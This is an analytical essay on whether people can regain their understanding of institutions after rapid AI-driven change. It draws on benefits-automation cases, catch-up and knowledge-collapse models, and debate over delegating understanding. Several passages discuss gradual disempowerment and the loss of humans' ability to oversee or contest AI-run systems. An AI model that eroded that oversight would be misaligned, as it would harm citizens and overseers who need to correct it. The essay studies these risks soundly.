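# Can human understanding catch up after a burst of AI-driven change?

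## What it would mean to lose and regain an understanding of institutions

People can steer, repair or challenge courts, tax offices, markets and hospitals only if somebody understands the rules and routines they run on. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to pack decades of technical and social change into a few years. In such a burst, a limited period in which change is many times faster than before, laws, software and organisations could change faster than people can learn how they work. It is an open question whether people could recover that understanding afterwards, and how long they would need. No society has been through a burst of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from theoretical models, the history of industrialisation, attempts to simplify government, studies of lost and relearned skills, and fields such as mathematics where AI already produces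 results faster than people absorb them.

### A benefits system as an example

An unemployment benefits system could have AI draft its regulations, write and maintain the software that applies them, and decide the appeals. Parts of such a system already exist separately, at various stages. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini model; a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's benefits department is testing a model that picks out claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions. Nevada has gone further with appeals. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, 2026) describes a Google-run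 tool that goes through hearing material, looks up state law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, which a human referee must then sign.

South Africa came closest to automating a whole programme, with much cruder technology. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the case in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). In 2020 the government launched a small monthly grant for people with no income. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases made the results of automated bank and database checks final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the target group was about 18.3 million people. One criterion counted any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

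A minister in charge of that programme would have needed to know why some ten million people had dropped off the rolls, and how the number would change if the deposit rule did. A caseworker needs narrower, more detailed knowledge of which record triggered a refusal, whether that record is right, and where the system tends to go wrong. Nevada's referees do similar work. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents. The agency says it has fixed both faults, but a referee who has never heard of them has little reason to look for others. A computer scientist who reviewed the contract and security documents also warned that reviewers might trust the drafts too much.

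The claimant needs to know less than either. She needs to know which fact counted against her and which rule made it count, and she needs somebody to dispute it with. Even that can be hard to get. South African applicants could appeal only online. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the Nevada paper, complains that claimants there may not know that AI wrote the ruling, cannot opt out, and may never find out why a wrong answer was wrong.

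### Institution, legibility, understanding and checking

An institution is a lasting system of rules, roles and records through which people act together, such as a court system, a market, a ministry or a firm. It continues even when its members are replaced, so a ministry would still be the same ministry if its staff left one at a time and newcomers took their posts. A crowd at a bus stop is not an institution because it has no such system to pass on.

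Legibility is how well people can follow how an institution works from records, rules and explanations they can read. A competent outsider can test it by reading the file on one refused claim and trying to reconstruct how the refusal came about.

The political scientist James C. Scott made the word current, but used it for the reverse case, how states make their subjects readable to officials. The premodern state, Scott wrote in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), was "partially blind", knowing little about its people's wealth, land or even identity. States remedied this with permanent surnames, standard weights and land surveys. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), gives an everyday example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for locals, but several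 other towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher needs "Route 77".

Scott's work also shows why legibility differs from understanding. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce or pine, all the same age, which crews could count and manage with a few simple rules. The foresters could survey these forests easily, but they did not know what kept them alive. Yields held up for nearly a century, then growth fell steeply once the trees had exhausted the soil that the old forest had built up.

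Understanding a system means being able to explain why it does what it does, predict what it would do if something changed, and notice when it goes wrong. Prediction is the best test because it is hard to fake. For example, one could ask the minister's staff how many more people would qualify if loans stopped counting as income, record their answer, then change the rule and compare the answer with the result.

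Checking means establishing that a result is correct or that someone followed a rule, and a person can do it without understanding why. It works if checkers who work separately reach the same correct verdict, even if none of them can explain it. Nevada's contract sets such a standard by requiring that state workers judge the tool's ruling right nine times in ten. The agency can use that score as an error rate for the cases it has tried, but not to predict which new law or unusual claimant will cause the next error. The South African grant shows a different limit. For each refusal, an auditor could have confirmed that a deposit had arrived and that the rule counted it as income. Every file would have passed, even though the rule itself was at fault. Philosophers disagree about whether a society could manage on checking alone.

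### Who holds the understanding

Sometimes one person has the relevant understanding, as when a caseworker knows the rules for her own type of claim. More often it is spread across a group. A benefits lawyer, a database engineer and a statistician may be able to explain a payment system together when none of them could do it alone, provided that each knows whom to ask. Citizens need a different and less detailed understanding, enough to recognise when the system has wronged them and to hold somebody responsible.

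Specialists can understand an institution that baffles everyone else. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade. A national market needed standard grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor so that the blend barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt they were losing money to a trick but struggled to explain how it worked.

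Nobody understood the whole of a modern society before AI either. The same essay draws on Herbert Simon, who studied both organisations and early AI, and argues that markets, bureaucracies and democracies exist because individual minds are too limited for the world they have to manage. Prices, official statistics and opinion polls are summaries that let people act together while ignoring nearly all the detail. The baseline is therefore a shared but incomplete understanding. The understanding gap is the part of how a society works that no person or group of people understands at a given time. A rule that only four people in the country can explain is just outside the gap.

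Against that baseline, recovery is a more modest goal than it sounds. Someone has to be able to explain each important part of an institution, and other people have to be able to find that person, but no one has to understand the whole.

### Why the question arises

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, describes the burst as a century of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate the pace, it replays the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months. But people would not speed up along with the technology, so the paper also imagines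 the century taking its usual hundred years, with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

The forecast assumes that AI will match the world's human researchers combined at almost all the thinking that research requires, which the two authors consider likely within two decades and possible well within one. It also assumes that AI research effort will keep growing afterwards. In early 2025 they estimated that this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the computing power for running models grew 2.5-fold. Human research effort was growing by about 4 percent a year.

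Extra effort yields less and less progress because the easy discoveries are made first and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year. To allow for further delays from slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. Even in their conservative case, where AI effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, the increase is ten-million-fold. That case excludes a self-sustaining loop in which AI keeps improving its own software, a development to which they give roughly even odds.

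The margin for experiments and equipment is an assumption, and a sceptic will question it first. The century is also an average, so mathematics and computing could advance rapidly while medicine made no progress and a benefits office hardly changed.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects this way of thinking as a relic of 1990s science fiction. It describes AI as one more social technology, like the market or the bureaucracy, in an industrial revolution that has already lasted two centuries. It also argues that government offices have to weigh goals that share no common measure, and that no optimising machine can settle such choices objectively. The US War Production Board, for example, had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. This point about trade-offs will outlast the essay's discussion of the weaknesses of language models, which will date quickly. It is also a reason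 to care about understanding, because whoever makes the choice needs to see what each option gives up.

A burst of AI-driven change in laboratories would make a benefits office incomprehensible only if the office also handed over its work to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why it might. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also pursue whatever a system already rewards, including harmful things, more effectively than people do. Problems spread between systems, since money can buy policies that bring in more money. In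 one of the paper's examples, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. People could eventually lose their influence permanently, even if no AI rebelled.

This argument is about incentives and influence, but it bears closely, if indirectly, on understanding. An office that employs clerks has to keep manuals they can read, but once the clerks are gone, there is little reason to pay for the manuals. Reliance on AI need not end that way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes deference from disempowerment, and treats deferring to an AI as harmful when it leaves people with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not their own.

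### Three routes back and two conditions

People who had lost track of an institution could learn about it faster with better teaching, perhaps from AI tutors. They could get better explanations, which would make each thing easier to learn. Or they could redesign the institution so that there was less to learn. For the South African grant, teaching would mean training caseworkers and advice centres in the rules, explanation would mean a refusal letter that identified the deposit that disqualified the applicant, and redesign would mean dropping the bank test.

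A court took the last course in January 2025, when the High Court struck down the regulations that authorised the automated checks. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, had begun proceedings in July 2023. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for August 2026. The High Court's ruling came two years and nine months after the regulations, with much of that time spent in litigation, even though the test at issue can be explained in a sentence. Redesign also has the drawback that Scott described, since a system made simple enough to understand may have lost something it needed.

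None of these routes is likely to restore much understanding unless change slows down. The Department of Transportation's general counsel wanted to take a rule from idea to finished draft in 30 days, where complex rules had taken months or years, and said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first version. Caseworkers cannot master rules that change again before they have finished learning them, and simple equations can describe how the speed of change compares with the speed of learning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits, because no feedback loop accelerates forever and electricity supply alone would probably stop the growth of the largest training runs within a decade. But they also think those limits are very high, so change could slow down long after the familiar institutions had gone.

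The other condition is that people keep the ability and the motive to learn. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. After the Gemini demonstration, some staff at the Department of Transportation thought their future job would be proofreading. The department had by then lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, through cuts that had other causes. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, described how reviewers grow complacent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

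Even outsiders motivated to scrutinize agencies' use of AI may not know which regulations to examine. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, points out that US agencies do not acknowledge which regulations they wrote with AI, and that readers may be unable to tell (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports mounting concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

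Papers disagree about how bad this could get. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop that people cannot escape. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, people become less able to judge the results, and eventually they cannot contest the arrangement even though they can still vote. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers the same loss of skill but calls the outcome avoidable if organisations keep independent fallback systems, experienced staff and a tested procedure for switching over. On that view, people must be able to take the work back in practice, whatever their legal rights. For a benefits system, the precaution could be as simple as one week a year in which caseworkers pay the claims and hear the appeals with the AI switched off.

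## Theory: how a gap between change and understanding opens and closes

How far people fall behind during a burst of change, and how long they need to catch up afterwards, depends on how fast they learn compared with how fast things change. The economists Nelson and Phelps found a simple way to relate the two speeds in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), while trying to explain why some American farmers adopted new techniques earlier than others. They attributed the difference to schooling. Educated farmers could understand the farm journals and the Department of Agriculture's advice, so they could pick out promising ideas early. Farmers who got less from the journals did better to wait until a neighbour had made money from the new method.

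### The Nelson–Phelps model

In the more realistic of the paper's two models, the technology people use moves towards the best technology available, and it moves faster when the gap between them is wider. Schooling raises the share of the gap that closes each year. As long as the best technology keeps improving, the technology in use ends up trailing it by a constant proportion. If the best technology stops improving, the gap shrinks towards zero.

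Nelson and Phelps wrote about using techniques, so applying their work to understanding is an adaptation. A farmer can plant a new seed profitably without knowing any genetics. Farmers also had money to gain from catching up, whereas a citizen gains little from working out how the tax office functions. Nelson and Phelps called their work "excessively simple" even for its original purpose.

Let T stand for everything there is to understand about how a society works, and A for the part that some person or group does understand. The understanding gap is then T − A, and the model becomes

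dA/dt = φ(T − A)

where φ is the catch-up rate, the share of the gap that learning closes each year. If T grows at a steady rate λ, the share understood, s = A/T, changes according to

ds/dt = φ(1 − s) − λs

The first term represents learning. The second represents dilution, which lowers the share when new things arrive that nobody understands, even if nobody forgets anything. The share settles at s = φ/(φ + λ), where the two terms cancel out.

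### A ten-year burst

Nobody has measured φ or λ for a real society, so the numbers here are illustrative. If people close a tenth of the gap each year (φ = 0.10) and the amount to understand grows by 2 percent a year (λ = 0.02), with both rates compounding continuously, the share understood settles at 0.10/0.12, or 83 percent.

T then grows by 20 percent a year in a ten-year burst, as much growth as in a century at 2 percent. The share that people understand falls below half within four years and is about 36 percent at the end. People understand about three times as much as before the burst, but there is more than seven times as much to understand, and the gap is 28 times as large.

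If change then stops completely, people need about 13.5 years to get back to 83 percent. If φ triples, perhaps because AI tutors teach much better than schools and manuals did, they need only 4.5 years. A complete stop is unlikely, though. If change goes back to 2 percent a year, the share rises slowly towards 83 percent without reaching it, and takes about 22 years to get to 80 percent. If the burst never ends, the share settles at 0.10/0.30, or about a third of society.

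### When learning depends on what people already understand

In this first version, people close a tenth of the gap each year whether they understand most of their institutions or hardly any. That is implausible in an office where new caseworkers learn from experienced ones and from manuals written by people who knew the system. When fewer people understand the system, newcomers should learn more slowly.

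Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, examined a version of the Nelson–Phelps model with this property. They were studying countries that trail a technological leader, and they allowed for the possibility that a country very far behind finds the leader's technology too remote to adopt. Leaving out their term for each country's own innovations and applying the rest to understanding gives

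ds/dt = φs(1 − s) − λs

The extra s in the first term slows learning as understanding shrinks. With φ = 0.12 and λ = 0.02, the share again settles at 83 percent, so both versions start at the same level. The table compares them, with change at 20 percent a year during each burst.

| | Learning depends only on the gap (φ = 0.10) | Learning also depends on existing understanding (φ = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
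| Share understood before the burst | 83% | 83% |
| Share after a ten-year burst | 36% | 22% |
| Years to regain 83% if change then stops | 13.5 | 24 |
| The same, if φ triples after the burst | 4.5 | 8 |
| Years to reach 80% if change resumes at 2% | 22 | 42 |
| Share after a twenty-year burst | 33% | 8% |
| Years to regain 83% if change then stops | 14 | 33 |
| Share if the burst never ends | settles at 33% | falls towards zero |

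The second version matters most because understanding can keep falling toward zero. In the first, faster change lowers the level at which understanding settles, but that level is always above zero. In the second, the share settles at 1 − λ/φ, and only if the rate of change, λ, is smaller than the catch-up rate, φ. Once λ exceeds φ, understanding declines for as long as the burst lasts, so the length of the burst matters far more than in the first version. Doubling it from ten years to twenty adds about four months to the recovery in the first version and more than nine years in the second. Both versions settle at 83 percent in ordinary times, so a society could go for generations without learning which one describes it.

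Cross-country data give some support to the second version, in which distant followers can fall behind for good. Benhabib and Spiegel fitted an equation that includes both versions as special cases to productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the second fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries that had less, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel say this comparison is not a formal test.

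In the same data, the threshold had risen to 1.95 years by 1995 because Americans had become better educated, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Most of the countries at risk had risen above it by sending more children to school, which the model represents as a higher φ.

Catching up in national productivity is quite different from learning to understand a court system. Those countries also had the advantage that people somewhere already understood the technology they were trying to adopt, and could teach it or write the textbook. A society might lack that advantage after an AI-driven burst of change. If only machines have worked with the new institutions in depth, people will depend on the machines to explain them.

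### The burden of knowledge

Both versions make optimistic assumptions about how much people can learn. In the first, people at the end of the ten-year burst learn 28 times as much each year as they did before it, because the gap is 28 times as wide. That assumption made some sense for farm techniques, since a long backlog of untried methods is likely to contain many profitable ones, but people don't get more time to learn just because there is more to learn.

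The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the burden of knowledge. As discoveries accumulate, each person can master a smaller share of them and has to specialise more narrowly. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) quoted Albert Einstein's 1932 complaint that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". He also presented recent evidence from scientific papers and patents that the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact the new work tends to have, and that this penalty was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

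Suppose the limit is strict, and the amount people learn each year keeps growing by only 2 percent a year, as it did before the burst. When the burst ends, they understand about 14 percent of their society. Even if nothing changes after that, they need another 90 years to get back to 83 percent, because the burst packed a century of change into ten years and they are still learning at the old pace. This case is pessimistic because it assumes no improvement in teaching and no simplification, but the outcome would be worse if people also forgot some of what they had learned.

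AI does not face the same limit. Jones pointed out that a model trained on nearly all available text can combine ideas from more fields than any single researcher could master. That would speed up discovery without improving human learning. But Jones was cautious about how much it would speed up progress, because finding a promising protein or material is often only the start of a research project, and the slowest remaining tasks limit the pace of the whole project. If those bottlenecks are severe, 20 percent a year is too high for λ.

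People have coped with the burden so far by working in teams. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models how AI might change the size of those teams. In the model, cheaper research at first lets laboratories take on more work and hire more people, but later AI does so much of the work that teams shrink. Fourie expects teams to start shrinking first in algebra, number theory and theoretical computer science, in about 2027 or 2028 if adoption is nearly complete. Data up to the end of 2025 show no effect yet. The forecast rests on many assumptions, but the mechanism could matter even if the dates are wrong. In the model, the leader supplies judgment and the other members carry out the work. If researchers acquire judgment by doing that work, automating it could leave fewer people able to lead.

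The Effective Altruism Forum post *against the burden of knowledge* disputes that this burden explains why progress seems to take more and more research effort, and mentions badly designed scientific institutions as another possible cause. If the post is right, people can learn more than the 90-year calculation assumes.

### Knowledge-collapse models

So far φ has been a fixed number. In practice people decide how hard to try, and they may try less when a machine gives them a good answer. Researchers have recently built several models of where that could lead.

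*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, which everyone can share, from knowledge of a particular case. A doctor needs to know both how a disease works and what is wrong with the patient. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system, and if she posts an explanation on a site such as Stack Overflow, other programmers learn from it. Her reward comes almost entirely from the repair, so she takes little account of what everyone else would lose if she stopped.

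In their model, AI gives each person accurate advice about their particular case, so people put in less effort and the flow of shared knowledge shrinks. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so a community has to keep learning to maintain its level of knowledge. The rate at which knowledge goes out of date plays the same role as λ in the Nelson–Phelps model. With less general knowledge, people also learn less from studying their own cases, which gives them another reason to put in less effort.

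Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4 percent, shared knowledge recovers from any level above zero, although it settles at a lower level when AI is more accurate. If people respond more strongly than that, shared knowledge recovers only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise falls towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy shared knowledge falls towards zero wherever it starts. The 4 percent figure comes from the particular equations and is not an estimate for any real profession.

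Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that compulsory training keeps doctors' effort from falling very far. The same would presumably be true of judges or air traffic controllers. It is less obvious what would keep up the effort of a claimant, or of a member of parliament reading a bill.

The basic model relies heavily on two assumptions, that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. The second no longer holds in mathematics, where, as Fourie notes, AI has fully resolved dozens of open problems. Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate this and add a version in which AI generates new knowledge. In that version, total collapse is impossible, but more accurate AI still reduces human effort, and the community can still get stuck at a low level. AI-generated knowledge also helps recovery less than it might seem to, because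 it still has to reach people before they can understand it.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured how much people cut their effort as AI improves, although the model's conclusions depend on it. The best evidence they find is that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis, or put the time they saved into harder problems and shared what they learned from those. The essayist Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike and generations never overlap, so there are no older people who still know how things work. Those people could matter a great deal to a society trying to recover,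 at least while they are alive.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes how relying on AI can narrow the range of what people know. Language models tend to reproduce common views and neglect rare ones. In Peterson's simulation, people can pay full price to sample the whole range of knowledge or use a cheaper AI source that covers mainly the middle. When the AI source is 20 percent cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. People can avoid this if they recognise that rare knowledge is valuable and pay for it. A benefits office that relied on AI to learn its own rules might understand ordinary claims well but not know how to handle a claimant with two part-time jobs and a foreign pension.

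People may also be able to stop the decline themselves. Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could learn from an AI, which in turn learned from the population. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises their results and reports that adding the AI did not in itself make the population better off, because easy copying crowded out original learning. The result changed when people who had copied a wrong answer could then learn for themselves. They can do that only if they find out that the answer was wrong and still have the means to learn.

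### Where the equations are too simple

Treating understanding as a single quantity leaves out most of what a government would want to know. A society that understood 36 percent of its workings might be fairly safe if that share included the courts, the payment systems and the power grid, and in serious trouble if it did not. T has no natural unit, so there is no neutral way to decide whether a new tax code counts for more than a new hospital routine. The catch-up rate will also vary between institutions, so average understanding could recover while one ministry remained incomprehensible.

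The model also leaves out forgetting, which can prevent a full recovery. If people forget 5 percent of what they understand each year after the burst because machines do the work, then in the first version their understanding never gets back above 67 percent, even if change stops completely.

Other omissions make the equations too pessimistic. Much of what a burst produces, such as new alloys, will not need to be widely understood, and institutions' rules and routines may change much more slowly than technology.

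T can also shrink. Legislators repeal laws, engineers retire old software, and mathematicians often find a shorter proof once they have a long one. Suppose a society scrapped half of T after the ten-year burst, all of it from the part that nobody understood. In the first version, the share understood would jump from 36 to 72 percent at once, and people would need only about five more years to reach 83 percent. This case is unrealistic, because nobody can safely choose what to remove from a system that nobody understands, but it suggests how much redesign could do compared with teaching.

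AI could help by condensing what people need to learn. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that condenses existing knowledge for researchers. This helps them when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant. Between those extremes, faster AI progress can slow innovation, because the AI filters out information that would later have proved valuable. Someone who repairs an institution from a summary of its rules runs a similar risk, because the summary may omit details that later turn out to matter.

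### The case for slowing change

In both versions, the level at which understanding settles depends only on the ratio of the speed of change, λ, to the speed of learning, φ. Halving the speed of change therefore raises that level as much as doubling the speed of learning. To stay at 83 percent during a burst of 20 percent a year, people would have to learn ten times as fast as before. Unless change slowed, AI tutors would have to produce enormous gains to make that possible. A later section examines the gains measured so far.

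Slowing the burst makes the gap smaller but delays full recovery. Suppose the same century of change takes twenty years instead of ten, with λ at 0.10. In the first version, the share of how their society works that people understand falls to 51 percent instead of 36, but it returns to 83 percent about 31 years after the burst began, compared with 23.5 years for the faster burst. Since the faster burst is better if only the date of full recovery matters, the argument for going slower rests on what happens before then. With the fast burst, people spend about nine years understanding less than half of how their society works, while with the slow one they never fall that low. Mistakes made in those nine years, such as handing over powers that are hard to take back, could outlast the gap.

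If learning depends on existing understanding, slowing has a further advantage when no one knows how long the burst will last. Change at 10 percent a year stays below the catch-up rate of 12 percent, so understanding never falls below a certain level, though a low one, even if the burst lasts much longer than planned.

In the case with a tipping point, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy is to withhold AI's personalised advice entirely until shared knowledge has recovered, and then to allow it with a permanent limit on its accuracy. Withholding the advice works only if the community is still above the tipping point that would exist without any AI. Below that point, the knowledge does not recover even without AI. Kallel and El Louadi consider this remedy politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool and check what they know, which also makes collapse less likely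 in the original model.

Slowing AI could mean retraining systems less often instead of holding back their capabilities. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an AI that pools people's beliefs. Some ways of weighting its training data reliably improve learning across different settings if the AI updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. The researchers also found that AI systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every setting they considered.

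Slowing everything would do harm that the equations leave out, such as delaying medicines, but a government could let laboratories run at full speed while limiting how often its own offices change their rules. If institutions changed by 5 percent a year during the burst, people would always understand at least 67 percent of them in the first version and 58 percent in the second. But some rules have to change because of what the laboratories produce. A benefits office could postpone a new appeals system for years, but it couldn't postpone its response to a sudden wave of redundancies.

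## Philosophical argument: must people understand, or only be able to check?

The length of a recovery matters only if people need to close the understanding gap. Few people know how a bank clears a payment, and most manage well without knowing. If checked results, good track records and trustworthy AI advisers were enough, a society could leave most of the gap open after a burst and lose very little.

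### The case for delegating understanding

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) described how much people already depend on others for their beliefs. Epistemic dependence means relying on someone else's reasons for a belief when one does not have those reasons and perhaps could not follow them. Hardwig, for example, believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence, and that relativity is correct without being able to read the mathematics. Both beliefs were rational because Hardwig had good reason to think that other people had good reasons for them. Anyone who refused to depend on others would have time to look into very little and would end up with cruder beliefs. A sensible layperson therefore defers to experts, since only they can tell whether an objection she raises is a good one.

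Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and another 50 collecting data, then went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events worth measuring. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. According to Hardwig, either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group as a whole knows them.

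Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can take the expert's place. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, points out that the standard account of scientific teamwork relies on trust, and people can trust only someone who can answer for their actions. If nobody understands everything a neural network learned in training, there is nobody to trust. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, replies that reliability is enough. Biologists who rely on AlphaFold2 to predict the shapes of proteins are entitled to do so as long as trustworthy researchers have tested it properly for that purpose. Ross, in *AI and the expert*, also treats the layperson's relation to the expert as a blueprint for using opaque AI. Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on such systems, but thinks this is a new kind of justification. If so, centuries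 of relying on human experts are a weaker precedent for relying on AI than they seem.

The best evidence for delegation comes from medicine. Heidari and Mohseni argue against delegation in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), but they concede that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and still use lithium that way. Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), adds metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years and whose mechanism is still partly unknown. Trials had shown that these treatments worked, and patients would have suffered if doctors had waited for an explanation.

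Human institutions have never been transparent either. Tshilidzi Marwala's *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) criticises unexplained decisions but grants that bias and complexity have always obscured how governments decide. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) notes that people's minds are often opaque to one another, and describes this kind of ignorance as a trade-off between the benefit of a result and the effort of following the steps that led to it. A claimant turned down by a tired official may never learn the real reason, and an AI system whose error rate auditors measured every month might well treat her better. On this view, people catch up once they have good evidence about which systems to rely on and for what. Gathering that evidence might take a few years of audits, whereas full understanding would take decades.

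However, AlphaFold2 makes delegation look easier than it would be in government. Biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with one determined in the laboratory, but nobody has a known correct answer against which to check a pension reform.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

In *Automation Without Understanding*, the mathematician Jun-Yong Park (2026) gives a small example of what checking can miss. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. A research team then used an automated system to try to turn the argument into a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The system lacked some of the mathematics it needed, so it filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a formal proof, but only by assuming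 the two deepest results it depended on.

AI systems soon got much further, and in October OpenAI released a large set of new results, many with formal proofs. Better systems will leave fewer gaps in their proofs. But a computer can check only the statement it is given, and as Park says, a proof can be valid even if the question it answers is badly specified.

In government, specifying the question is often the hard part. To see what was wrong with South Africa's deposit rule, someone had to know what the grant was for and how poor people handle money.

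A defender of delegation can answer that AI could choose the questions too, perhaps better than ministers do. Heidari and Mohseni consider the strongest version of this objection, in which the AI knows people's values perfectly. They compare it to an AI that can predict an election with certainty. Its prediction still could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and choose. People also work out what they value partly by arguing about it. They would let AI propose priorities, as long as people set the standards, give reasons for what they adopt and can really say no. Their argument is persuasive for a choice between spending on pensioners and spending on children, but much less so for the layout of a claim form, and they are content to delegate routine choices.

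Track records have a different weakness, which a burst makes worse. Ortmann's standard is reliability in a given context, and Heidari and Mohseni warn that a system with an accurate record may not stay accurate in a new domain. When laws, jobs and technology all change within a year, last year's error rate was measured under conditions that no longer hold. Delegation is therefore riskiest during the burst. It becomes easier to defend once conditions settle, because auditors can then build a record that stays relevant.

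### When AI takes over the objecting

Hardwig accepts epistemic dependence only if the chain of people who trust one another ends with somebody who has the evidence. Building on this, Heidari and Mohseni argue that relying on a human expert is acceptable because the understanding still exists in a person whom others can question and hold to account. If no human understands an AI system's output, the chain has no such person at its end.

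Other machines could do the final checking instead. In an essay for United Nations University, Marwala suggests that AI powerful enough to make important decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) questions this, partly because a model that checks its own work cannot detect errors it makes consistently. That objection is weaker if the checker is a separate system with different training, though the two might share blind spots if they learned from much the same data. The paper's more basic objection is that checking is about whether an answer is correct, but somebody who understands the answer must still accept responsibility for using it.

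Heidari and Mohseni argue against counting AI systems as members of the community who could carry its understanding themselves. Their main reason is that understanding lets a society explain, predict and contest what happens to it only if people have that understanding. They add that AI systems currently stake no reputation on what they claim and face no sanctions from colleagues, though this could change. They also accept that human checks would be less pressing if someone solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims and could verify the solution. The practical argument for understanding therefore depends partly on whether that can be done, which is still an open technical question.

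A harder objection is that science has always lost understanding. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Science has coped, so AI may be nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni see two differences. When researchers stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers, and anyone could still question them. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the result, whereas AI can carry out the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would have exposed its mistakes.

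Their test case is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. An AI-generated proof may follow no strategy that anybody understands. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) gives a similar answer to the objection that most people could never follow scientific theories anyway. Jeannot replies that with AI, specialists might not follow them either, and would then be unable to extend a theory or tell when it breaks down.

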